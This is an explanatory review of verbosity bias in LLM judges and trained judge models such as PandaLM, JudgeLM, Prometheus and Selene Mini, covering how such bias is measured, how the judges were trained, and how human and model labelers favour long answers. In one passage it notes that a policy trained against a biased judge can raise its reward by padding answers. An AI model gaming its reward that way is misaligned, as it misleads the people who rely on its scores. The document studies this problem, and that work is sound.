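# Fine-tuned judge models and verbosity bias: does training a judge remove the preference for long answers or build it in?

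## What is a trained judge, and what counts as verbosity bias?

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two, usually from other language models. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, check the output of products already in use, and supply the reward when they train a new model. Researchers have known since at least 2023 that judges can favour long answers over better short ones. Training a model specifically to judge might remove that preference or cause it.

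### Why models judge other models

A travel blog post or an explanation of inflation for a five-year-old is hard for a program to mark because, unlike a multiple-choice question, it has no single right answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, fail on such tasks, and that human ratings are slow and expensive. They proposed using a strong general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which can grade thousands of answers quickly and explain each grade.

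LLM judges spread quickly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes their use in hundreds of documented commercial deployments. Many organisations now use them alongside or instead of human reviewers, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), a trade-press report on Google's advice for auditing judges. That advice lists a preference for longer answers among the known faults.

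### Prompted and trained, generative and scalar

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that has been instructed to judge but not trained to do so. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treats such a judge as a model plus a prompt, so the same model with two different prompts counts as two judges. A trained judge is a model fine-tuned on examples of judgments or preferences, such as PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J, Prometheus or Selene. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) attributes the appeal of trained judges to cost and reproducibility, since a research group can run its own small judge cheaply and still have the same judge next year. Every trained judge learns from a labeler, the person or model whose preferences served as the right answers in training.

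Judges also differ in the task they perform. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, it grades one answer at a time. According to Zheng and colleagues, pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of chatbots. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Single-answer scoring avoids this problem, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and its grades tend to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts may also depend on which answer comes first, so careful testers present each pair in both orders.

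Judges also differ in the form of their output. A generative judge writes its verdict as text, often with reasons. A scalar reward model outputs only a number for each answer. Some researchers, including Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call it a discriminative judge. To compare two answers, one runs the model on each and sees which number is higher. Because it scores each answer separately, it can't favour an answer for being first or second.

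Most scalar reward models learn from pairwise labels, and the link between a pair of scores and a choice is usually the Bradley-Terry formula. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two answers to the same question. The chance that the labeler prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the labeler has a 50% chance of choosing either one. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. During training, the developers adjust the model's weights until the formula assigns high probability to the labeler's choices.

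Developers can use either kind of judge to provide the reward when they train another model, called the policy. A generative judge used this way is a generative reward model. A judge's bias toward padding matters more here than in a one-off comparison of chatbots, because the policy can raise its reward by padding its answers.

### When is a preference for length a bias?

Zheng and colleagues gave the early definition of verbosity bias, in which a judge favours longer responses "even if they are not as clear, high-quality, or accurate" as shorter ones. Later authors define it in much the same way, some under the name "length bias". Preferring a longer answer is a bias only where the extra length adds nothing of value. Longer answers are often fuller. They may cover an exception that the short one leaves out, or show the working, and a judge that picks the longer answer for that reason is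 judging correctly. Counting how often a judge sides with the longer answer therefore does not, by itself, establish a bias.

One answer to the question of how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk is "Ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." A padded version might read: "For a firm yolk, ten minutes is the right time. In other words, if a firm yolk is the goal, boil the egg for ten minutes. Once the ten minutes are over, cool it in cold water." The padded version gives the same advice in several times as many words, so a judge that prefers it is rewarding length. But if the first answer is compared with just "Ten minutes," a judge ought to prefer the longer one, because the extra words give advice the cook can use.

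Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built a test on this contrast. It has 50 padded pairs, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a short answer without adding facts, from 64 words to 178 on average. It also has 25 truncated pairs, in which a thorough answer of about 485 words faces a copy of itself cut to roughly 40% of that length. Different kinds of judge should leave different traces:

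| What drives the judge's choice | Padded pairs | Truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Picks the longer answer | Picks the longer answer |
| Completeness | Calls a tie or picks the shorter answer | Picks the longer answer |
| Neither | No lean either way | Right about half the time |

Truncated pairs cannot reveal a preference for length, because a good judge and a biased one will both choose the full answer. They serve as a check on the padded pairs, since a judge that shows no preference for padding might recognize that it adds nothing, or might be unable to tell a full answer from an incomplete one.

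Zhou and colleagues start from the principle that a verdict should depend only on how well each answer does the task. They define bias as a systematic change in verdicts when answer quality stays fixed but the surrounding context or features irrelevant to the task, such as wordiness or tone, vary. They distinguish this from ordinary judgment error. If a judge accepts a neat explanation of why the square root of 36 is 7, and the correct answer beside it has the same length and tone, the judge has made an arithmetic error, because no irrelevant feature swayed the verdict.

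A judge has a related fault, style bias, when it favors answers for their presentation, such as headings, bold text, lists or a confident tone, regardless of content. Style bias is hard to separate from verbosity bias because turning a paragraph into a formatted list usually makes it longer.

### Correlation between length and verdict

The easiest measure of verbosity bias needs no special data. It is the Pearson correlation, across a set of ordinary answer pairs, between the judge's verdict and how much longer answer A is than answer B. Norman and colleagues use this measure. A value near zero means the length difference does not linearly predict the verdict, and a positive value means longer answers tend to win.

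The calculation does not account for the quality of the answers. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs. A perfect judge will choose the longer answer 70 times, and the correlation will normally be positive even though the judge has no bias. The correlation can also miss a real bias. It could be close to zero for a judge that rewards padding in factual answers and punishes it in stories, or for one that favors length only when one answer is far longer than the other. Comparing the judge's correlation with that of expert human verdicts on the same pairs would help with the first problem, provided the experts do not favor length themselves. Norman and colleagues used one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring length, and do not extend their findings to others.

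### Pairs edited to add padding

A more direct approach is to change an answer's length and see how the judge's verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues did this with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals, so that a list of five became a list of ten. The judge fails if it rates the longer version as better. It is hard to argue that the extra length is worth anything, but few real answers repeat themselves so crudely.

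Soumik's padded pairs are more natural. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter. A judge that picks the longer answer in 25 of 50 pairs, the shorter in 10, and calls 15 ties scores +0.30. A negative score indicates a preference for brevity, which a simple failure rate would not show.

The pairs have flaws, though. In 16 of the 50, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these and scored them by which answer was actually longer. This gets the lengths right, but the longer answer in those 16 pairs is the unpadded one, so choosing it doesn't show a preference for padding. Expansions that add "elaboration" without new facts pose a less clear-cut problem, since a beginner may find the elaboration useful.

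JudgeBiasBench, a test by Zhou and colleagues, covers twelve kinds of bias, including length. For each bias, they sampled 500 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection in which people had marked the better answer. For length, they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one. They kept only the rewritten pairs on which a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the original human choice, which left 291. Two human annotators checked 16 of these and found that the better answer was still better in all 16, and that the rewriting had worked as intended in 15.

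Sixteen is a small sample, but it gives some reassurance about the labels. Since both answers change, a flipped verdict could come from the padding on the worse answer or from the loss of something trimmed from the better one. The filter, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also a judge, and it removed any pair whose padding misled it, so the remaining pairs are probably somewhat easier than the full set.

From these pairs Zhou and colleagues compute a bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of a judge's correct verdicts that turn wrong once the irrelevant feature is in place:

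BSR = (pairs judged right before the edit and wrong after it) / (pairs judged right before the edit)

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right. After padding, 20 of those 80 verdicts flip to the wrong answer. The BSR is 20/80, or 25%.

The BSR divides by 80 instead of 100 to exclude the judge's original mistakes, since a pair the judge already got wrong reveals little about the effect of padding. But if the judge got some of those 20 pairs wrong because the worse answer was already longer, the BSR doesn't count that bias. It also doesn't count changes in the other direction. If the judge gets 5 of those 20 pairs right after the edit, the BSR is still 25%.

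Leaving out flips from wrong to right matters most for erratic judges. A judge that chose at random would get about 50 of the 100 pairs right, then get about 25 of those wrong the second time, for a BSR of 50% despite having no preference for length. About 25 of its wrong verdicts would also become right, which would reveal the randomness. A judge with a real bias flips mostly towards the padded answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the number of flips in each direction, pooled over all the biases that apply to a judge, and these counts make a BSR much easier to interpret.

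### Adversarial pairs

In the last approach, researchers collect pairs in which the worse answer looks better and count how often the judge picks the right one. LLMBar, from Zeng and colleagues, has 419 pairs, each with one answer that follows the instruction and one that departs from it. The 100 pairs in the "Natural" set come from existing preference data, heavily filtered to leave only pairs with an objectively better answer. The other 319 are "Adversarial". For the largest group of these, the researchers matched each instruction with a similar but different one. A weak model answered the original instruction and a stronger source answered the similar one, so the wrong answer is the more polished of the two. GPT-4 wrote the altered instructions for a second group and the wrong answers for a third, and the researchers wrote the last group by hand.

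For the automatically generated candidates, they then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct. So the set consists of cases that misled one family of judges. It is a good stress test, but a score on it doesn't estimate how often a judge errs in ordinary use. It also doesn't test length alone, because a judge may prefer the wrong answer for its tone or formatting, and the wrong answer need not be the longer one.

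EvalBiasBench, by Park and colleagues, is narrower and much smaller. It has 80 pairs of answers in six categories, and 17 of the pairs target length. Each pair is shown in both orders, which gives 34 test items for length, so a single pair can change a judge's length score by about six percentage points. In the other five categories, Park and colleagues kept each answer less than twice as long as the one it was paired with, to stop length from affecting the results.

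One of the length pairs uses a request for a quick adventure story that includes the words "sailors" and "boat". The long answer has a captain, a treasure map and a dragon, but neither required word. The short answer is four plain sentences about three sailors who take out a boat, so it is the right choice. A judge that picks the long story may prefer long answers, or it may have made the ordinary error of not checking for the two words. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. An edited pair can, at least partly, because it includes the judge's verdict from before the edit.

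Park and colleagues found their categories by running six existing judges on older tests and studying the failures, and they drew on examples from that process for their benchmark, EvalBiasBench. Two of the six were trained judges, Auto-J and Prometheus 2, and the other four were general models, including versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The failures of these six helped determine the cases on which they were later scored, so their results probably look somewhat worse than they would on fresh pairs, which affects any comparison between judges. Park and colleagues recommend the benchmark only as a supporting test, since some of its misleading answers are handmade and real models may seldom write anything like them.

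## How were JudgeLM, Prometheus and similar judges trained, and did their makers control for length?

The best-known trained judges date from 2023 and 2024, when open models judged poorly from a prompt alone. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports that the chat model Vicuna-13B, when asked to grade pairs of answers, gave no usable pair of scores for 77% of the questions. GPT-4 could do the job but was expensive. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) estimated that grading four model variants at four sizes on 1,000 test items with it could cost more than $2,000. Researchers therefore had GPT-4 or the cheaper GPT-3.5 produce a large set of judgments once, then trained a small model to reproduce them.

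The case for training a judge has since weakened. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that the strongest general models, with no extra training, now compete with scalar reward models trained for the task. The early judges are now mostly of historical interest, but how they were trained shows where a preference for length could arise and which developers tried to prevent it.

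### Copying the verdicts of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built the judge in *PandaLM* to help choose training settings for a chat model, by comparing the answers the model gives when trained in different ways. To train the judge, they took instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000, and collected answers from five open models of about 7 billion parameters each (LLaMA, Bloom, Cerebras-GPT, OPT and Pythia). For each pair of answers, GPT-3.5 picked the better one or declared a tie, gave a short reason and wrote its own reference answer. It also judged the pairs in reverse order, and Wang and colleagues discarded any pair on which the two verdicts conflicted.

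They used the remaining 300,000 examples to fine-tune LLaMA-7B to reproduce GPT-3.5's verdict, reason and reference answer, and also trained a 70-billion-parameter version. Training on the reasons and reference answers as well as the verdicts raised the 7B judge's agreement with human labels from 47% to 59%.

The filter removes examples in which position affected GPT-3.5's judgment, but not those in which length did. Wang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to consider conciseness and check for unnecessary repetition, which should discourage padding. But the same instructions also listed comprehensiveness, which favors longer answers, and GPT-3.5 may not have followed them closely.

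JudgeLM used a stronger labeler and more varied answers. Zhu and colleagues sampled 105,000 questions from four public collections and gathered answers from 11 open models. They added each question's reference answer to the pool and drew pairs at random. GPT-4 scored both answers from 1 to 10 and then explained the scores. The labels cost about $4,000. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of the questions and kept 5,000 for testing.

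They prompted GPT-4 to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of each answer, so detail counted in an answer's favor by design. The prompt did not define when detail becomes padding. JudgeLM itself uses the same prompt.

This also limits a check that Zhu and colleagues ran on whether JudgeLM unduly favors GPT-4's answers. JudgeLM preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's in 59% of pairs and GPT-3.5's in 16%. Zhu and colleagues examined 500 of GPT-4's wins, found its answer more accurate, detailed and relevant in 482 of them, and concluded that it had won on quality. They may well be right, but they counted detail as a merit, so their check can't separate useful detail from excess.

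Auto-J, which Junlong Li and colleagues released in 2023, is a 13-billion-parameter judge built on LLaMA-2 and meant for many kinds of request. It can compare two answers or score one. *Self-Judge* (2024) describes Auto-J as distilled from GPT-4, meaning that it learned to judge from GPT-4's output. *Self-Judge* also presents its own judge as the first trained without GPT-4's scores. That is true only if we exclude the scalar reward models that others had already trained on human preferences, but it suggests how heavily the field relied on GPT-4. If GPT-4 favored long answers, several judges could have learned the same preference from it.

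### JudgeLM's three corrections

Zhu and colleagues identified three biases in their judge, which they called position, knowledge and format bias, and proposed a remedy for each. They tested the remedies on a small version of JudgeLM, with 7 billion parameters and 3,500 training examples.

JudgeLM used swap augmentation to reduce position bias. Suppose GPT-4 gave answer A an 8 and answer B a 6, with A shown first. Swap augmentation adds a second copy of the example with B first, and each answer keeps its score. Position then no longer predicts which answer wins. With this change, the share of test pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders rose from 73.5% to 78.9%. But swapping the answers does not change their length, so if GPT-4 preferred A because of its padding, both copies train the judge to make the same mistake.

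Knowledge bias arises when the judge relies on knowledge from pre-training that is missing or wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the judge accepted that Intel and AMD are mainly cloud-software companies. The remedy, reference support, puts a reference answer in the judge's prompt and uses new verdicts from GPT-4, which has also seen the reference. Agreement with GPT-4 rose from 75.9% to 80.2%. A reference helps the judge catch a false claim in a long answer, but it gives no guidance on how to score a true answer that repeats its point. A long reference might also make the longer answer look closer to the ideal.

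Format bias is the drop in a judge's performance when it is trained without reference answers and then given them in use, or the reverse. The term does not refer to headings or bullet points. A judge trained without references agreed with GPT-4 75.9% of the time without a reference and 73.1% of the time with one. Zhu and colleagues used a method called reference drop, which removes the reference from a random part of the training examples and substitutes the verdict GPT-4 had given without it. The judge trained this way reached 76.9% without references and 80.4% with them. Reference drop changes the prompt but not the answers being judged, so any link between length and winning stays in the data.

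A judge that praises brevity in its explanation hasn't necessarily taken length into account, as one of their examples of position bias shows. The task was to categorize four flowers. One answer gave each flower a type, such as shrub or annual, and the other just repeated the list. The judge gave an 8 to whichever answer came first and a 6 to the other. It praised the detail when the categorized answer came first, but called the bare list "concise and accurate" when that came first.

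### How Prometheus balanced length

Kim, Shin and colleagues treated length as a problem from the start. They wanted a judge that could grade an answer against any criterion a user cares to write down, such as whether a non-expert could follow it. Such a criterion, with a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means, is a rubric. They built the training data in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics themselves.
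2. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions, each with a reference answer that would earn a 5. This made 20,000 instructions.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five further answers, one for each score, with feedback explaining the score. This made 100,000 answers, 20,000 at each score.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, in 7B and 13B versions, to write the feedback followed by the score.

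Here GPT-4 was given a score and wrote an answer to fit it, rather than judging existing answers. This avoids one source of verbosity bias, since GPT-4 never had to choose between a long answer and a short one. But GPT-4 might write less when asked for an answer worth 2 out of 5, and a judge trained on the result would then learn to give short answers low scores.

To prevent this, Kim, Shin and colleagues counted the sentences in each reference answer and told GPT-4 to use the same number in the answer it was writing. The prompt added that the rubric, and not length, should determine quality. They describe the sentence count as crucial for evening out the lengths. When they plotted the results, most answers were close to 200 tokens long at every score. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

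Prometheus's developers used a sensible method to balance length, but it achieves less than it may seem to. In balanced data, length doesn't help predict the score, so training doesn't push the judge toward favoring long answers. But the data contains few excellent answers of 50 tokens or poor ones of 500, so it does little to train the judge to ignore length. If Llama-2-Chat already favored longer answers, that preference could survive.

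Answers with the same number of sentences can also differ in other ways. The prompt for the reference answers specified as much detail as possible, in several paragraphs, a list or a series of steps, unless the rubric was about brevity. The prompt for the five graded answers specified their length but not their layout. If GPT-4 laid out its better answers more carefully, the judge could have learned a style bias even from data perfectly balanced for length.

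Kim, Shin and colleagues also checked Prometheus after training by plotting the length of test answers against their scores. Neither Prometheus nor GPT-4 gave higher scores to longer answers. The check is weak, as they partly acknowledge. One of the two test sets, Feedback Bench, came from the same procedure as the training data, so its answers probably differed little in length. The other, Vicuna Bench, used answers from real chat models and is more informative, but neither set included answers designed to mislead a judge with extra words. The researchers left the question of whether length bias passes into fine-tuned judges to future work.

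### Prometheus 2 and weight merging

The first Prometheus could only score one answer at a time. To compare two answers, it had to score each separately, which gave no winner if the scores tied. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) reused the earlier data to build a successor that can both score single answers and compare pairs. Each instruction already had five answers with known scores, and five answers make ten pairs, so 20,000 instructions gave 200,000 pairs. The answer with the higher score was the winner, and GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two.

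The control for length still applies, because GPT-4 wrote both answers in a pair to match the sentence count of the same reference answer. The winner should therefore seldom be much longer than the loser. Kim, Suk and colleagues also made "A" and "B" the correct verdict equally often.

They then trained two separate judges from the same starting model, one on single scores and one on pairs, and merged them. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers, its weights, and two copies of one model have weights that correspond one to one. The simplest merge takes a weighted average of each:

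θ_final = α · θ_direct + (1 − α) · θ_pairwise

Here θ_direct stands for the weights of the judge trained on single scores, and θ_pairwise for those of the judge trained on pairs. With α = 0.5, a weight that is 0.2 in one judge and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4 in the merged model. The released models use a variant called DARE-Linear, which drops a random part of the changes training made to each judge's starting weights and rescales the rest before combining them.

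Merging worked better than training one model on both kinds of data. With Mixtral, the larger of the two starting models, joint training gave an average correlation of 0.595 with GPT-4's scores, and merging gave 0.670. On pairs that people had judged, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 79.2%. Merging two judges trained on the same task brought no such gain, which suggests that the benefit comes from combining the tasks. Kim, Suk and colleagues don't fully explain why merging works. It was not meant to reduce bias, and if both judges had inherited a preference for long answers from their starting model, there would be no particular reason to expect averaging their weights to remove it.

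### Selene Mini and mixed public data

By 2025, developers could train judges on many public collections of judgments instead of generating a new one with GPT-4. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. In some examples the judge must choose between two answers, and in others it must give a score or answer yes or no. The developers kept the verdicts already in the data, which for answer pairs typically came from human annotators.

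What they added was the argument. For every example, they made up a wrong verdict to set beside the right one. In a pair this was the opposite choice, and on a five-point scale it was a score two points off. A language model then wrote one critique in support of the right verdict and another in support of the wrong one. The judge trained on both with a combined objective:

L = L_DPO + α · L_NLL

The first term, from direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the right critique and verdict more likely relative to the wrong ones. The second is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the right critique and verdict. The developers weighted the two terms equally (α = 1). PandaLM, JudgeLM and Prometheus learned only by imitating good judgments, while Selene Mini also learned from bad ones.

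Selene Mini's developers, unlike JudgeLM's, name length bias as a known fault of LLM judges, along with position bias and a preference for a model's own output. They randomized the order of the answers to counter position bias. They also filtered four of the largest datasets with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, and removed critiques that argued for one verdict and ended with another. The main text describes no step that balances the lengths of winning and losing answers. Contrasting right and wrong verdicts doesn't balance them either, because the label decides which verdict is right. If annotators chose an answer for its padding, the judge is trained to treat that answer as correct, with a critique explaining why. ArmoRM's preferences, whatever they are, also affected which examples stayed in.

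### What the agreement scores measure

Developers usually report how well their judge agrees with another judge, human or machine. In the table, percentages are shares of matching verdicts, and decimals are correlations between scores, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The GPT-4 column shows how GPT-4, in various versions, did on the same test. The figures for Auto-J, Prometheus 2 and the second Prometheus row come from Kim, Suk and colleagues.

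| Judge | Compared with | Judge | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | Human verdicts on 999 pairs | 59.3% | 66.5% |
| PandaLM-70B | The same 999 pairs | 66.9% | 66.5% |
| JudgeLM-33B | The same 999 pairs | 75.2% | 66.5% |
| JudgeLM-33B | GPT-4's verdicts on 5,000 test questions | 89.0% | Labeler |
| Auto-J-13B | Human verdicts on Auto-J's test pairs, without ties | 76.6% | 83.1% |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | The same Auto-J pairs | 80.0% | 83.1% |
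| Prometheus-13B | Human scores for 45 answers | 0.897 | 0.882 |
| Prometheus-13B | Human scores for 2,000 answers (FLASK) | 0.449 | 0.679 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | The same FLASK answers | 0.555 | 0.679 |

Selene Mini's headline figure is an average over 11 benchmarks of different kinds, 0.756 against 0.743 for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

Prometheus's correlation of 0.897, the most quoted of these numbers, rests on only 45 answers, each with its own rubric, and the researchers left out mathematics and coding. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.82 to 0.94, so the small lead over GPT-4 is weak evidence that Prometheus judges better. On FLASK, a larger test with 12 broad rubrics, its correlation was only 0.449.

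A judge's agreement with its labeler is a poor measure of its bias, because a judge that shares the labeler's bias scores higher than one that doesn't. Suppose GPT-4 labels 100 pairs and gets 10 wrong because it preferred the padded answer. A judge that copies every label scores 100%, while one that gets all 100 pairs right scores 90%.

Something like this may have happened with position bias in JudgeLM, where reducing the bias clearly improved the judge but didn't raise its agreement with GPT-4. The plain 33B version, without the three corrections, agreed with GPT-4 on 90.1% of the test pairs and gave the same verdict in both orders on 87.9%. With the corrections, consistency rose to 91.4%, well above GPT-4's 85.8%, but agreement fell to 89.0%. The corrected version was also trained to work with references, which could account for the drop.

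Human verdicts are a better test if the annotators don't share the bias and the answers differ enough in length for it to matter. Wang and colleagues came closest to meeting the first condition by training their annotators to consider conciseness and watch for unnecessary repetition. JudgeLM-33B beat GPT-4 on their pairs, so a trained judge can do better than the model that labeled its training data.

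A single percentage mixes many kinds of error. Wang and colleagues recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict. PandaLM-7B had 297 ties, while the annotators found only 105, so at least 192 of its roughly 407 errors were ties where the annotators had picked a winner. The overall score doesn't show how many of the other errors were related to length.

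## Do the people and models who label the training data prefer longer answers?

People who vote on chatbot answers tend to pick the longer one, and GPT-4 did the same when researchers tested it as a labeler in 2023. It is harder to tell how much of this preference is bias, because the longer answer is often better.

### Human voters

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) uses votes from the data-labeling company's chat application, where users sometimes see two models' answers side by side and say which they prefer. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These length differences are very large, and the win rates don't isolate the effect of length, since the models that write the most may also be the best.

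One way to separate the two is to add length to the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) does this for Chatbot Arena, the research group's website where visitors question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ·z)))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is the weight voters give to that difference. Without the last term, a model that wins votes by writing long answers looks stronger than it is. For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore gives 0.33 (20/60) when the shorter answer has 20 tokens, but only 0.02 (20/1,020) when it has 500.

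The fitted weight was 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of decided votes between equally strong models. That advantage is modest in a single vote, but controlling for length and formatting reordered the leaderboard. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

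Most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that use them. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included. Voters may also respond to things other than length and markdown, and *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emoji counts and emotional tone to the controls.

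These results don't show that voters reward length for its own sake, because the weight on length could partly reflect other qualities of longer answers. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be right. The regression's weight on length includes some of that advantage. Scale AI ran a similar analysis and found that users preferred longer answers, richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Users are unlikely to enjoy waiting, so loading time is probably a proxy for something else, perhaps an impression that the model is thinking harder.

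The preference for longer answers is much weaker in some datasets. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzes, chosen answers were only about 2.9 words longer on average than rejected ones. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers capped at 300 words, found that both people and LLM judges slightly preferred the longer answer. When the two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, LLM judges picked the longer one about 60% of the time, and people did so slightly more often.

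### Do experts do better?

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers compared pairs of answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality, set by varying its instructions, for example on how deeply to analyze a point. The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level 67% of the time, but those answers were also usually longer, so the result doesn't show whether the lawyers looked past length.

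Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-quality answer in each pair to reverse which answer was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the better answers' original advantage above chance was associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it.

Suppose lawyers choose the answer meant to be better 70% of the time when it is also the longer one, which is 20 points above chance. On this estimate, length accounts for about 13 of those points and everything else for about 7. If the answer meant to be better were instead the shorter one, the 13 points would count against it, and lawyers would choose it only about 44% of the time.

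Even so, Yang and colleagues don't call the whole effect a bias. Good legal work covers edge cases and competing readings, which takes space, and a longer regenerated answer may also be more complete. Their experiment is better evidence than the voting data because they changed the length themselves, but they couldn't change only the length.

Medicine offers a clearer sign that preferred answers are not always better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning answers to clinical cases were systematically longer than losing ones, and that preferred models tended to do worse on the safety-critical criteria.

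### GPT-4 as a labeler in 2023

The early trained judges learned mostly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so those two models' preferences matter more for them than the public's do. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested both models for a preference for longer answers.

They first had a small chat model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders, and they counted a draw if its two verdicts differed. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. As they point out, the longer answers may have been better.

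For a baseline they turned to HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations in which people had marked the more helpful of two replies. The people leaned toward longer replies as well, so the researchers asked whether the models leaned further. Their measure is a difference between two error rates, with the human choice counted as correct:

Verbosity bias = P(model disagrees, when the person chose the shorter reply) − P(model disagrees, when the person chose the longer reply)

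A model that disagreed with people 20% of the time when they chose the longer reply and 50% of the time when they chose the shorter one would score 0.30. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Saito and colleagues concluded that both models favored length more than people did, and that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5.

The paper acknowledges that its score ignores how much longer the longer reply is. A second weakness is that labeling errors could inflate the score. Suppose the longer reply is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and people mislabel one pair in five regardless of which reply is longer. They will choose the longer reply in 62 pairs, wrongly in 6 of them, and the shorter reply in 38, wrongly in 14. A model that always picks the better reply will then disagree with them on 6 of the 62 (10%) and 14 of the 38 (37%). Its score is the difference between those two rates, 0.27, even though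 it has no length bias.

We don't know how much of GPT-4's score of 0.328 came from mistakes in the labels, but GPT-3.5's higher score on the same data is some evidence that it preferred long answers more strongly. The finding doesn't hold everywhere. In *PARIKSHA*, people favored long answers more than the models did. Saito and colleagues cite earlier work on summaries in which GPT-4 preferred shorter texts when grading them one at a time for accuracy and coverage. A labeler's preference for length seems to depend on the task.

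### Which answers are longer in the training sets?

Park and colleagues compared the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the data used to train existing judges. In most of these training sets, the chosen answer was more often longer than shorter. They deliberately reversed this pattern in their own OffsetBias data.

They attribute the length of the preferred answers mainly to GPT-4, which wrote most of them and tends to write at length. If so, the labelers may not have preferred long answers at all. They could have picked GPT-4's answer because it was correct, over a short and mistaken one from a weaker model, and most of the preferred answers would still be long.

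In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, rejected answers are also short more often than chosen ones. Many of the chosen answers come from large commercial models, and most of the rejected ones come from smaller models. Its developers note that in long-form writing, more extensive answers often contain more useful information.

But authorship can't be the explanation for every judge. GPT-4 wrote none of the answers that PandaLM was trained to compare, and it wrote both the good and bad answers for Prometheus. If long answers win in a set like PandaLM's, either the labeler preferred length or the longer answers were better. We can't tell which from word counts, but either could teach a judge to associate length with winning.

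### Padding and markdown in newer models

Developers can now choose from many models to label their data, and these models have different preferences. Soumik tested five of them between April and June 2025 on the padded pairs described earlier, where a positive score means a preference for the longer answer. Soumik also measured style bias with 50 pairs that presented the same content in markdown and in plain prose, in both orders. The table lists these scores alongside the correlations that Norman and colleagues found for the same five models in March and April 2026.

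| Model | Padding score | Markdown score | Correlation of length with verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

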